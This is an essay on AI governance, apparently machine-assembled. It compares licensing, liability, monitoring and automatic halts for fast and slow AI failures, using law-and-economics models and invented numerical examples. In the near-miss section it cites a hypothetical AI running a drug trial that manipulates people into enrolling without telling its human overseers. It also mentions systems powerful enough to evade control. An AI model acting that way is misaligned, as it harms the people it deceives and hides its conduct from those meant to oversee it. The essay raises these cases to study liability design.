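# Matching governance tools to the speed of AI failure

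## Fast failures, slow failures and four ways to govern them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm at very different speeds. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer on AI legislation, gives a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and a faked video that spreads in the last days of an election as examples of fast harm. Its examples of slow harm are a biased system for deciding loans and the gradual loss of trust in information. To limit such harms, governments can require official permission before anyone uses a system, make its owner pay for damage afterwards, monitor the system while it runs, or require a device that stops it automatically.

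The choice of governance tool should depend on how fast a failure unfolds, because a rule that works against a harm taking ten years may be useless against one taking ten minutes, and vice versa. A lawsuit filed in the third year of a biased lending scheme can still protect later borrowers, but nobody could file one in time to stop an attack on a power grid that lasts minutes. An automatic cut-off might save the grid, but a similar device would probably not trigger during ten years of unfair loans, since each day of lending looks much like the day before.

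### Fast compared with what?

Whether a failure is fast or slow depends on how quickly people can respond, as well as on how long the failure takes. A fire that needs an hour to spread is slow for a town with a fire station but fast for a farm two hours from the nearest one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which contains a formal model of AI catastrophe, defines speed only by elapsed time, with "fast" meaning minutes to days or weeks and "slow" meaning months to years.

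Chemical engineers instead compare the speed of a failure with the time needed to respond. Their measure is process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function operates. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the danger limit by the rate at which the measurement is rising. One gas compressor has an alarm set at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C, so if its temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), there would be ten minutes to respond. An industry guideline allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide and act. In all three emergencies that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, the time available fell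 well short of that, and they concluded that an alarm to a human operator was not effective protection.

The speed of an AI failure can be compared with people's response time, which is the time they need to detect the failure, decide what to do and stop it. An abrupt failure does most of its harm before people can complete those steps. A slow-building failure does its harm over months or years, often in small amounts spread over many people. Many failures fall between the two, such as a fault that runs for a week.

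On this definition, an abrupt event can last quite a long time if the system it affects, such as a forest, adapts slowly. The National Research Council's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002) describes an abrupt change as one so rapid and unexpected that human or natural systems have difficulty adapting. Its leading example is the end of a cold period about 11,500 years ago, when most of the warming in central Greenland took about ten years.

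The word "can" in the definition matters. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for halting dangerous machines, describes a fatal accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. Anyone there could have stopped it within seconds, so the failure was not abrupt in the sense used here, even though people were slow to decide. Likewise, a harm that runs for ten years because nobody looked is slow-building, even if most of the damage is over by the time somebody checks.

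Whether a failure is abrupt also depends on who is responding. An engineer on duty may need minutes. Courts need years, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the pending lawsuits that connect chatbots to psychosis and suicide as an example of that delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major laws also typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while AI abilities improve from month to month. The same failure can therefore be abrupt for a parliament but manageable for the company running the system.

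### Size, visibility, reversibility and latency

A failure's speed is different from its size, though the two are easy to confuse. A trading program that loses one customer's savings in a minute fails abruptly but does little harm to the wider world. A harm can also be both enormous and slow. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which arrive as one sudden event, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up.

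Visibility is also separate from speed. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) study what they call creeping crises, and they track how fast a threat develops separately from how much attention it gets. The two often diverge. AIDS killed Americans for years while politicians did not speak of it, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. A slow failure gives people time to act, but they may not use it. Fast failures can also go unseen, as when an intruder copies a company's files overnight and leaves no trace.

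Whether anyone can undo a harm also does not depend on how fast it happens. An engineer may be able to restore access within hours after a program wrongly locks ten thousand people out of their accounts in one minute. But voters cannot "un-vote" a manipulated election, however long the manipulation took, and Curl and Rozenshtein treat reversibility as its own reason for acting early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that once people have acted on harmful outputs, or the effects have reached other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier consequences. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the way a manufacturer can recall a product.

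Latency is the delay between a harmful act and the appearance of the harm. Suppose a thief copies a bank's customer records in four minutes and takes out loans in the customers' names a year later. The theft is over before anyone can respond, but the harm has a latency of a year, so a bank that discovers the theft in the first week can still warn every customer. If the bank doesn't discover the theft, the delay only makes the loans harder to trace back to it.

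A failure can also change speed partway. The National Research Council illustrates this with a ball resting in one of two cups on a tilting track. A gentle push on the track makes the ball rattle and settle back. A slightly larger push sends it over the middle into the other cup, where it stays after the push ends. The track and the ball set the speed of this change, which is faster than the push that caused it. In the climate, the cause of such a change may be too small to detect. Boin and colleagues describe crises that follow the same pattern, building slowly for years before they erupt, and these may take a long time to fade. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe also ends abruptly, when a triggering event brings down an already weakened system. People facing such a failure have years to respond before the break and perhaps minutes afterwards.

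### The arithmetic of delay

How much does a slow response cost? That depends on how the harm grows. The simplest case is harm that accrues at a constant rate *r*. If *T* is the response time, the loss before the stop is

*loss = r × T*

In an invented example, a lender's software overcharges 2,000 customers by $5 a month each, so *r* is $10,000 a month. The lender needs 18 months to notice, 5 months to decide what to do and 1 month to correct the software, so *T* is 24 months and the loss is $240,000. An instant off switch would remove the final month and save $10,000, while halving the time to notice would save $90,000. When harm is steady, every month of delay costs the same, so the longest step, here detection, offers the most room for savings.

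Harm that feeds on itself behaves differently. If the total starts at *L* and doubles every *d* minutes, then

*loss = L × 2^(T/d)*

and each further delay of *d* minutes doubles the loss. Take another invented case, in which a faulty program has lost $1,000 at the start and the total doubles every 5 minutes. Its owners need 30 minutes to notice, 20 to decide and 10 to stop it. That makes 60 minutes, or twelve doublings, and a loss of about $4.1 million. Five minutes more would bring it to $8.2 million. If the owners cut their response time in half, to 30 minutes, the loss would be $64,000, which is a saving of more than 98 percent. The lender who halved its response time would save 50 percent. An automatic device that stopped the program after 10 minutes would hold the loss to $4,000.

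The losses can't keep doubling, because the program eventually runs out of things to damage. If its owners had only $1 million to lose, the money would be gone after about 50 minutes, and stopping the program at minute 60 would save nothing. That would be an abrupt failure in the strict sense, but until the money ran out it would look just like the other failure, with losses of no more than $8,000 in the first 15 minutes.

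### Four tools and when they act

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) sorts legal tools by when they apply: before a dangerous act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, or after harm has occurred. Lawyers call tools that apply before harm *ex ante* and those that apply after it *ex post*.

Licensing and testing come earliest. Under licensing, an activity may not begin or continue without official permission. Shavell's examples include a nuclear plant that the authorities do not allow to operate and a restaurant that may not open until it passes a safety inspection. Pre-deployment testing examines a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone releases or uses it, and a regulator can make a licence depend on the results. If this works, the failure never starts, so response time does not matter. The drawback, as Curl and Rozenshtein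 point out, is that somebody has to predict the harm, and for a technology with as many uses as AI the resulting rule may be far too broad.

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, comes last because payment follows the harm, though the prospect of paying can make a company careful long before. That prospect is weaker when a company is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes, or when nobody sues. Each customer of the invented lender lost $120 over two years, too little for most people to hire a lawyer. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that liability may undercompensate scattered groups whose losses are individually small but large in total.

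Continuous monitoring covers the period in between, using measurements, inspections or incident reports to watch a system in operation so that people can correct problems. In the arithmetic above, it shortens detection, but it doesn't help with the other two steps unless somebody acts on the findings. Coverage is far from complete. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an industry survey in which organisations reported 82 percent confidence in their ability to govern their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), although only 47.1 percent of the agents were actively monitored.

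A circuit breaker is a device that automatically halts an activity when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. In American stock markets, for example, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Because a circuit breaker's designers decide in advance when it should act, the only delay is the time the machinery needs. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a rule of thumb among safety engineers that an automatic response should take less than half of the process safety time. A circuit breaker can also fail to act. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty sensor kept an alarm silent while a tank filled, and a separate switch that should have cut off the flow also failed. The tank overflowed and exploded. The opposite error is a false halt, which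 stops an activity when there is no danger and causes losses.

Discussions of AI "kill switches" tend to conflate circuit breakers with shutdown orders, in which a person or an authority decides to stop the system. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses "kill switch" both for refinery equipment that halts a process when it senses danger and for proposals that would let officials order a stop. The paper also lists questions to settle before an order, and answering them takes time: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that mechanism, how officials can reach them, and how anyone will check that the stop worked.

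Whoever issues an order can take account of things that no designer foresaw, which may well justify an hour's delay, but some failures happen too fast to allow one. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder moved from one computer to others on the same network in 27 seconds, too quickly for any process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, so it has reason to publicise alarming figures, but even an intruder ten times slower would need only four and a half minutes.

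Perez had two language models sort some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to intervene for fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, and mostly the technical means for vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or on their own.

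### The simple rule

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that for fast-moving harms, action in advance may be essential if later remedies would come too late to matter. A bolder and more complete claim would be that abrupt harms call for prior permission and automatic halts, while slow harms call for monitoring and liability.

Both halves of the rule are appealing. When losses double every five minutes, the only steps sure to come in time are those taken beforehand. When losses grow by $10,000 a month, a regulator has time to watch, learn and intervene, and a court can still make the lender pay. Whether the rule is right matters because, on Perez's account, existing law is weak at both ends of the scale. It struggles with small harms that somebody must interrupt before they add up, and with catastrophes that unfold too quickly for a court or an agency to build a record.

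For now the rule is a hypothesis. Stock exchanges, nuclear plants, welfare agencies and AI companies have all had fast or slow failures with some of these tools in place and others missing, so we can check the rule against what happened.

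## Liability or safety rules: how speed changes the economic answer

Economists have compared safety rules with liability since the 1970s, and their standard theory only partly supports the simple rule of using safety rules for abrupt failures and liability for slow ones. Liability deters poorly when a failure is abrupt and enormous, but it also deters poorly when harm is slow and scattered. It works best when harm appears promptly, has an obvious culprit and costs no more than the culprit can pay.

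### Who knows, who can pay and who sues

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, lists four factors that should decide between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each tool costs to run.

Liability has the advantage over safety rules when the people running a risky activity understand it better than the government does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Suppose a man wants to chop down a tree beside his neighbour's garage. No agency knows how likely the tree is to hit the garage, so it makes sense to let him decide how to cut it and to make him pay for any damage. Pasteurising milk is different, since an agency can easily find out how to do it safely.

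Liability gives a company less reason to be careful if it is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. A firm with $5 million in assets loses the same $5 million whether it does $10 million of harm or $10 billion. A safety rule requires the firm to take precautions however little it owns. Liability also deters less when victims are unlikely to sue. They may not know who hurt them, may find out decades later, or may have lost too little to bother. A safety rule doesn't depend on their suing, because it applies before the harm.

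Liability is usually cheaper to run than safety rules because courts act only after an accident, whereas a government must pay its inspectors whether or not one happens.

Speed mostly affects whether the injurer can pay and whether anyone sues. The hypothetical lender's customers each lost too little to sue, but its owners could have limited the total loss to $30,000 by catching the fault in the third month. After an abrupt failure, the company responsible owes for all the damage the failure could do, which may be far more than the company has.

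Speed only roughly predicts whether liability will work, though. A slow leak from the only factory in a valley is easy to trace, and its victims will probably sue. A company can also easily repay a sudden loss to a single customer.

### The model

Shavell put the argument into mathematics in a companion paper. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, *x* is what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, and *h* is the harm if one happens. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society wants to minimise

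*x + p(x)h*

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. Spending should therefore rise until one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If every victim sued and the firm could always pay, the firm would face the same sum as society and would choose the same level of care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits this result to the economist John Brown, who published it in 1973. In reality victims sue only with some probability *q*, and the firm can pay no more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

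*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the firm spends too little. It will still spend more when it could do more harm, but only up to the value of its assets. A firm worth $80,000 is no more careful about an accident that would cost $100,000 than about one that would cost $80,000.

Regulation here means a level of care that a firm must reach before it may operate, so it is closest to licensing. The regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but not how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a firm of average danger. Safer firms then have to overspend on care, and more dangerous firms are allowed to take too little care.

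The choice between liability and regulation depends on how likely victims are to sue (*q*) and how much firms can pay (*y*). If victims always sue and firms can always pay, liability alone is best and the ideal safety standard is zero. If *q* or *y* is somewhat too low, the best policy uses both tools. A safety rule sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms above it. That minimum should be lower than it would be without liability, since lawsuits also give firms a reason to take care. If *q* or *y* is very low, no firm does more than the rule requires, and liability adds nothing. Regulation also works better when firms are alike, because one standard suits nearly all of them.

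Shavell gives an example in which firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. A regulator working alone should require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, liability alone works better than that rule, but combining liability with a required minimum of $70 works better than either. With $70,000 in assets and a 65 percent chance of a suit, the combination is still best, and the minimum rises to $76. With $60,000 and 50 percent, the minimum returns to $86.12 and liability makes no difference.

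The analysis so far assumes that firms know their own risks. Shavell also considers firms that misjudge a danger the regulator understands. If the true harm is much larger than they think, regulation does better than liability, because a firm guards only against the lawsuits it expects. This may matter more for abrupt failures, since a company that underestimates a slow harm can correct itself as complaints come in. Shavell's model, unlike models of learning over time, does not include such corrections.

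### Three failures in numbers

An invented example shows how much these effects could matter. All sums are in millions of dollars, and the probability of an accident is

*p(x) = 0.1 · exp(−x/10)*

With no care at all, the probability is 10 percent, and every $10 million of care cuts it by about 63 percent. Let *H* stand for *q* · min(*h*, *y*), the payment that the firm expects if an accident happens. The firm keeps spending until another dollar of care saves it only a dollar, which gives

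*x = 10 · ln(H/100)*

and leaves an accident probability of 10/*H*. If *H* is below $100 million, the firm spends nothing. Replacing *H* with the full harm *h* gives the level of care that is best for society.

| | Harm | Assets | Chance of suit | Care chosen | Best care | Accident probability | Probability with best care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, traceable harm | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 1% | 1% |
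| Slow, scattered harm | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 23.0 | 5% | 1% |
| Abrupt catastrophe | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 39.1 | 69.1 | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Liability works perfectly when harm is prompt and traceable. When harm is slow and scattered, the firm saves $16.1 million by taking less care, which raises expected harm by $40 million. The firm that risks an abrupt catastrophe is the most careful of the three because it could lose everything it owns. But it still takes far too little care, saving $30 million while adding $190 million to expected harm.

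A regulator could do better than liability without knowing the harm exactly. Suppose it required the level of care that suited its own estimate of the harm. Its rule would do worse than liability only if that estimate were more than twenty times too low for the catastrophe, or off by more than a factor of five for the slow harm.

That comparison favors the regulator because it assumes that somebody knows which precautions work. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that anyone knows this for advanced AI. He prefers liability because it leaves the problem to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and because it would give a company that isn't confident in a system a reason to wait six months for better tools. This is a strong argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against licensing, since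 a regulator can make a company wait without knowing how to make its system safe.

Courts could also correct for slow harm by multiplying damages. If a court knows that only one victim in five sues, it can multiply the damages by five. The firm then expects to pay the full $1,000 million on average and spends the ideal $23.0 million on care. Payments beyond the victim's own loss are called punitive damages, and Weil's summary of a longer article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, describes offsetting unlikely lawsuits as their typical use. The firm's assets limit this remedy. Five times $1,000 million is $5,000 million, which is all the firm has. If only one victim in ten sued, the multiplied bill would be twice what the firm could pay. A multiplier would achieve nothing for the catastrophe, because the firm already stands to lose everything.

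### When the harm appears decades later

A long delay before harm appears can weaken deterrence even if someone is certain to sue, because the firm may have closed by then. A firm with a 5 percent chance of closing each year has about a 21 percent chance of surviving thirty years. If the harm takes thirty years to appear, that firm will be about as careless as one that has only a one-in-five chance of being sued.

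The firm may also discount the future, counting a dollar owed later as less than a dollar owed today. At 10 percent a year, a bill for $1,000 million due in thirty years counts as $57 million now. That is below the $100 million at which spending on care starts to save the firm money, so the firm spends nothing and the accident probability stays at 10 percent. A society that discounts at 3 percent would count the same harm as $412 million and want the firm to spend about $14 million. The firm would spend that amount despite the delay if it were sure to survive and discounted at the same rate as society.

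Asbestos, a mineral fibre that builders and shipyards used for insulation, is the obvious historical test. It causes lung scarring, called asbestosis, and cancers that often appear twenty to forty years after a worker first breathes the dust. British factory inspectors documented the scarring among textile workers in 1930. In the United States, Clarence Borel began work as an insulator in 1936, learned in 1969 that he had asbestosis, sued the manufacturers and died the next year. In 1973, 37 years after he started the job, a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favour, which opened the way for later claims.

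Asbestos companies did eventually have to pay. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 with some 16,500 lawsuits pending, although it was still solvent by ordinary accounting. By 1995, the trust that took over its debts to victims was paying only 10 percent of each claim's value. Carroll and colleagues at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, at a cost of $70 billion to companies and insurers. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to lawyers and other expenses. At least 73 companies had gone bankrupt.

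Asbestos lawsuits eventually led to $70 billion in payments, but these came too late to influence anyone deciding in the 1940s how much dust workers should breathe, unless that person already expected them. This fits the theory, but asbestos isn't a clean test because latency wasn't the only thing that protected the industry. Some manufacturers concealed what they knew, and American law generally prevented workers from suing their own employers. Safety rules also have a poor record, since governments could have acted forty years before the courts did but mostly didn't. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but applied them only to certain factory processes, and the United States had no national workplace limit under its modern safety law until 1971.

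Some laws, such as the European Union's product liability rules, also end the right to sue after a fixed number of years.

### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Shavell's case for using both tools depends on some victims not suing or some firms being unable to pay. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine them that holds even if every victim sues and every firm can pay in full. They studied negligence, the more common form of liability, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. But a firm has to choose its precautions years before it learns what standard the court will apply.

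Let *C(x)* be the cost of care, *A(x)* the expected cost of accidents, and *R(x)* the chance that a court will demand more care than *x*. The firm minimises

*C(x) + A(x)R(x)*

Uncertainty about *R* can tempt the firm to spend too little on care, because it might skimp and still escape payment. It can also give the firm a reason to spend too much, because each bit of extra care makes a finding of negligence less likely. Kolstad and colleagues proved that firms overspend when the uncertainty is small and underspend when it is large. Firms also underspend when the ideal level of care is expensive or when they believe courts will be lenient.

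Uncertainty about the court's standard may have only a modest effect. In the earlier example of prompt, traceable harm, the ideal spending is $23.0 million. If the firm's guesses about the standard form a bell curve centred on that figure, it would spend about $25 million with a standard deviation of $4 million and about $21 million with a standard deviation of $16 million. A one-in-five chance of a lawsuit reduced spending far more, to $6.9 million.

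In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a safety rule helps when firms spend too little on safety. A firm knows that no court will accept less than the legal minimum, so it raises its estimate of what a court will require and takes more care. The minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care, because the fear of a lawsuit leads the firm to make up the difference. When firms already spend too much, the same rule makes things worse. Safety rules and liability therefore complement each other when the law is very uncertain, as it was for genetic engineering in 1987, but not when it is settled, as it was for car accidents. AI is much closer to genetic engineering in this respect.

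Kolstad and colleagues suggest that safety rules might be used alone if a lawsuit has no chance of success. Their examples are a harm so new that its effects are unclear but possibly catastrophic, and a harm that affects many people but each so slightly that a victim might not notice it. These examples resemble the abrupt catastrophe and the slow, scattered harm in the table, and they don't assume that anyone goes bankrupt.

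### Charging companies for near misses

Lawmakers could remove the uncertainty about negligence by making developers strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would do this for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. In Shavell's terms, strict liability raises *q*, the chance that a firm has to pay, but doesn't change *y*, the firm's assets, so a company that owns $5 billion and does $100 billion of damage still pays only $5 billion.

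Weil makes the main proposal for closing that gap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Since no court can collect for a catastrophe after it happens, Weil would have courts charge for the risk beforehand, by awarding punitive damages when an AI system does a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In an example from Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part instead of telling its human overseers. Those people could sue for their injuries. Under Weil's scheme, the company would also pay for the risk of disaster it created by deploying a system that behaves this way.

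These payments could be very large. In the interview, Weil imagines a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which puts the first risk at $1 billion and the second at $80 billion, even if only people now alive count. Courts generally use lower values than regulators do, and Weil would spread the total over all the cases in which the company is able to pay.

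How well this works depends on how common near misses are. In the abrupt catastrophe from the table, the harm is $100,000 million and the firm can pay only $5,000 million, which leaves $95,000 million uncharged. Suppose near misses are 19 times as common as catastrophes, and care prevents both in the same proportion. A court could then close the gap by charging the firm $5,000 million for each near miss, and the firm would spend the ideal $69.1 million on care. If near misses were only five times as common, the firm would spend $57.0 million, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 0.03 percent instead of 0.01 percent. With no near misses, it would spend $39.1 million, as it would without the scheme.

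Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the scheme can't reduce a risk that is unlikely to produce "warning shots". In a reply to a reader of the online summary, Weil adds that the scheme's effect depends on whether decision-makers expect such warnings, because a company that expects none has no reason to fear the charge.

An abrupt failure may still come with warning. A type of fault that would destroy a power grid in minutes might first cause small blackouts over several years, each of which could lead to a lawsuit. The scheme fails for a disaster with no smaller version, such as one that only becomes possible once a system is powerful enough to evade control altogether. It could also fail if the warning came too late. Weil points out in a summary that in a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI abilities, courts would not decide early cases in time to change how companies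 behave. Weil thinks legislation is the better route because legislatures, unlike courts, could announce the charge in advance.

American law is also an obstacle, because courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the victim's actual loss. Weil is less worried about juries, and thinks their estimates of the risk can be rough as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because a company deciding whether to release a system responds to the payment it expects on average.

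More troubling, a company might learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For instance, it could train a medical system never to mislead volunteers without changing whatever made the system prone to mislead. That would end both the lawsuits and the warnings of a larger failure. Weil proposes that courts award large punitive damages only when the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This is the right test in principle, but it requires a court to know how the two risks are connected, which AI researchers may not know.

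Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find a similar limit using a formal model. An AI product such as a self-driving car can cause ordinary losses and also carries an extreme risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for. The law can make companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses, much as Weil proposes for near misses. Chen and Hua find that this can discourage companies from giving products too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if it reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can produce efficient results when research makes the product safer in general, but not when research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk. This is probably because a company that works only on preventing the catastrophe still pays just as much for ordinary accidents, so it gets little reward for the effort. The abstract of their later version, in *The Economic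 Journal*, adds that regulations limiting the extreme risk can perform better.

Weil's second line of defence for a world with few warnings is compulsory insurance. A company could train or release a powerful system only after persuading an insurer to cover it, and the required cover would grow with the system's dangerous abilities. An insurer might well be more cautious than an enthusiastic developer. But requiring an insurer's agreement is a form of licensing, with the insurer acting as the regulator.

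The insurer can run out of money too. As Weil understands it, liability policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. If insurance doubled the sum available after the abrupt catastrophe from $5 billion to $10 billion, and the insurer required enough care to protect its own money, spending on care would rise from $39.1 million to $46.1 million. The probability of the catastrophe would halve to 0.1 percent, which is still ten times the ideal.

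Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that insurers are most comfortable with risks whose victims and losses are easy to identify. Major insurers have begun to pilot policies for chatbots' false statements, but private insurers find it much harder to cover sudden attacks on infrastructure and gradual, diffuse harms. Some writers would accept a cap on developers' liability, which makes the risk easier to insure. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, looks to nuclear power, where the law caps the operator's liability, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of AI catastrophes. On Shavell's model, though, any cap below the full harm weakens the incentive to take care, just as a shortage of assets does, so somebody would still have to require the missing precautions before the system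 runs.

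## When waiting teaches something: learning, thresholds and reversibility

In Shavell's model a firm chooses its precautions once, but real companies and governments can watch a technology for a few years and then change course. Being able to wait is valuable if damage rises smoothly and people can go back to what they did before. It is much less valuable if damage jumps at some threshold, or if people can discover a harm only by causing it.

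### Prices against limits

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways for a government to control something such as pollution. The government can charge a price, such as a tax on every tonne, and let firms decide how much to emit, or it can limit the quantity. If it knew exactly what removing pollution costs, the two would give the same result, because for any limit there is a tax that leads firms to emit that amount. The results differ because the government has to act before it knows the cost.

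Economists call the cost of removing one more tonne the marginal cost, and the good that this does the marginal benefit. Weitzman's measure of the advantage of a price over a limit is

*Δ = σ²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)*

where Δ is the expected gain from using the price. The variance σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of marginal cost. *C''* is the rate at which marginal cost rises as firms remove more pollution, so it is positive. *B''* is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, and it is negative, because the first tonnes removed do the most good. The price is better when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls.

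Suppose, to invent some figures, that the government's estimate of marginal cost is typically wrong by $10 a tonne, so σ² is 100, and that marginal cost rises by $2 for every extra thousand tonnes removed. If the damage curve is flat, each tonne of pollution does nearly as much damage as the last. Let marginal benefit fall by only 50 cents per thousand tonnes. Then

*Δ = 100 × (−0.5 + 2) / (2 × 2²) = 18.75*

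which means that the price is better by $18,750. On a steep curve, where marginal benefit falls by $8 per thousand tonnes, Δ is −75, and the price is worse by $75,000.

The difference comes from what firms do when the government has guessed wrong. If removal costs $10 a tonne more than expected, firms that face a tax remove 5,000 fewer tonnes. They save $25,000 more than they pay in extra tax. The extra pollution does more damage than the tax covers, by $6,250 on the flat curve and by $100,000 on the steep one. In this example, the tax's advantage over a limit can never exceed $25,000, however flat the curve, but its disadvantage grows without bound as the curve gets steeper. Weitzman noticed the same asymmetry and thought cautious planners would often prefer limits because of it. If a rescue needs a certain number of aircraft, a government should order them, since offering a price might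 bring too few.

### Harms that build up

Many slow harms depend on a total that grows over years. The damage from carbon dioxide depends on how much has collected in the atmosphere, and Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's analysis to harms of this kind. In their model

*stock this year = (1 − decay rate) × stock last year + emissions this year*

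The cost of control depends on this year's emissions, but the damage depends on the accumulated stock. One year's emissions barely change that stock, so an extra tonne does about the same damage whether firms emit a little more or a little less that year. The marginal damage curve is therefore nearly flat, which favours a price.

Newell and Pizer estimated that a carbon tax fixed for one year brought more than three times the net benefit of a limit, assuming annual emissions of 5 billion tonnes of carbon and an existing excess of 170 billion. The damage curve would have to be 7,300 times steeper for the limit to do as well, or 360 times steeper if the policy were fixed for forty years. Limits compare better with taxes if the stock decays slowly or if people care more about the future. They also do better if one year of unexpectedly high costs tends to follow another, because the resulting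 errors then pile up instead of cancelling out.

These figures assume that damage rises smoothly. If polar ice melts once the stock passes some level, damage rises very steeply there, and a limit may be the better tool. Newell and Pizer conclude that regulators should set a limit now if the threshold is close, but can start with a price and switch later if it is distant.

This lets a regulator compare the time left before a threshold with the time it needs to act. Imagine that 90 percent of a hospital's doctors can still diagnose patients without AI, that the share falls by two points a year, and that below 60 percent the hospital couldn't cope with a computer failure. The hospital would reach that point in 15 years. If a new rule takes four years to pass and put into effect, the regulator can watch for 11 years at most. But nobody is likely to know exactly where the threshold is. If it might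 be 80 percent, the regulator has only one year.

So a slow harm sometimes needs a fixed limit, contrary to the simple rule, and a fast harm that can do little damage may not need one.

### Is liability a price?

Liability resembles a price because a company that expects to pay for harm can decide how much to prevent, while licensing resembles a limit because a company has to meet the requirement whatever it costs. Neither comparison is exact, and the differences matter most at a threshold.

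A tax of the kind Weitzman studied charges the same for every tonne of pollution. A court that awards full damages charges for the harm done, so the bill jumps when a company crosses a threshold. A company that knew this and could pay would stay well away from the threshold even without a fixed limit. Liability therefore avoids the weakness of a flat tax. It fails at thresholds mainly for Shavell's reasons, because the damage beyond them is more than the company owns or because victims do not sue.

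Licences usually prescribe precautions instead of capping harm, and Weitzman gives a practical reason for this. Nobody can easily measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. When harm is that hard to measure, a price is at a disadvantage even if the damage curve is perfectly flat. This weakens the case for using liability against slow AI harms such as a loss of trust in information, which a court could hardly quantify.

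### Two models of AI that disagree about waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea of learning over time to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors can return to the old technology and others cannot. In schools, one of their examples, it may be impossible to take language models away once students rely on them, even after everyone can see that the models harm learning.

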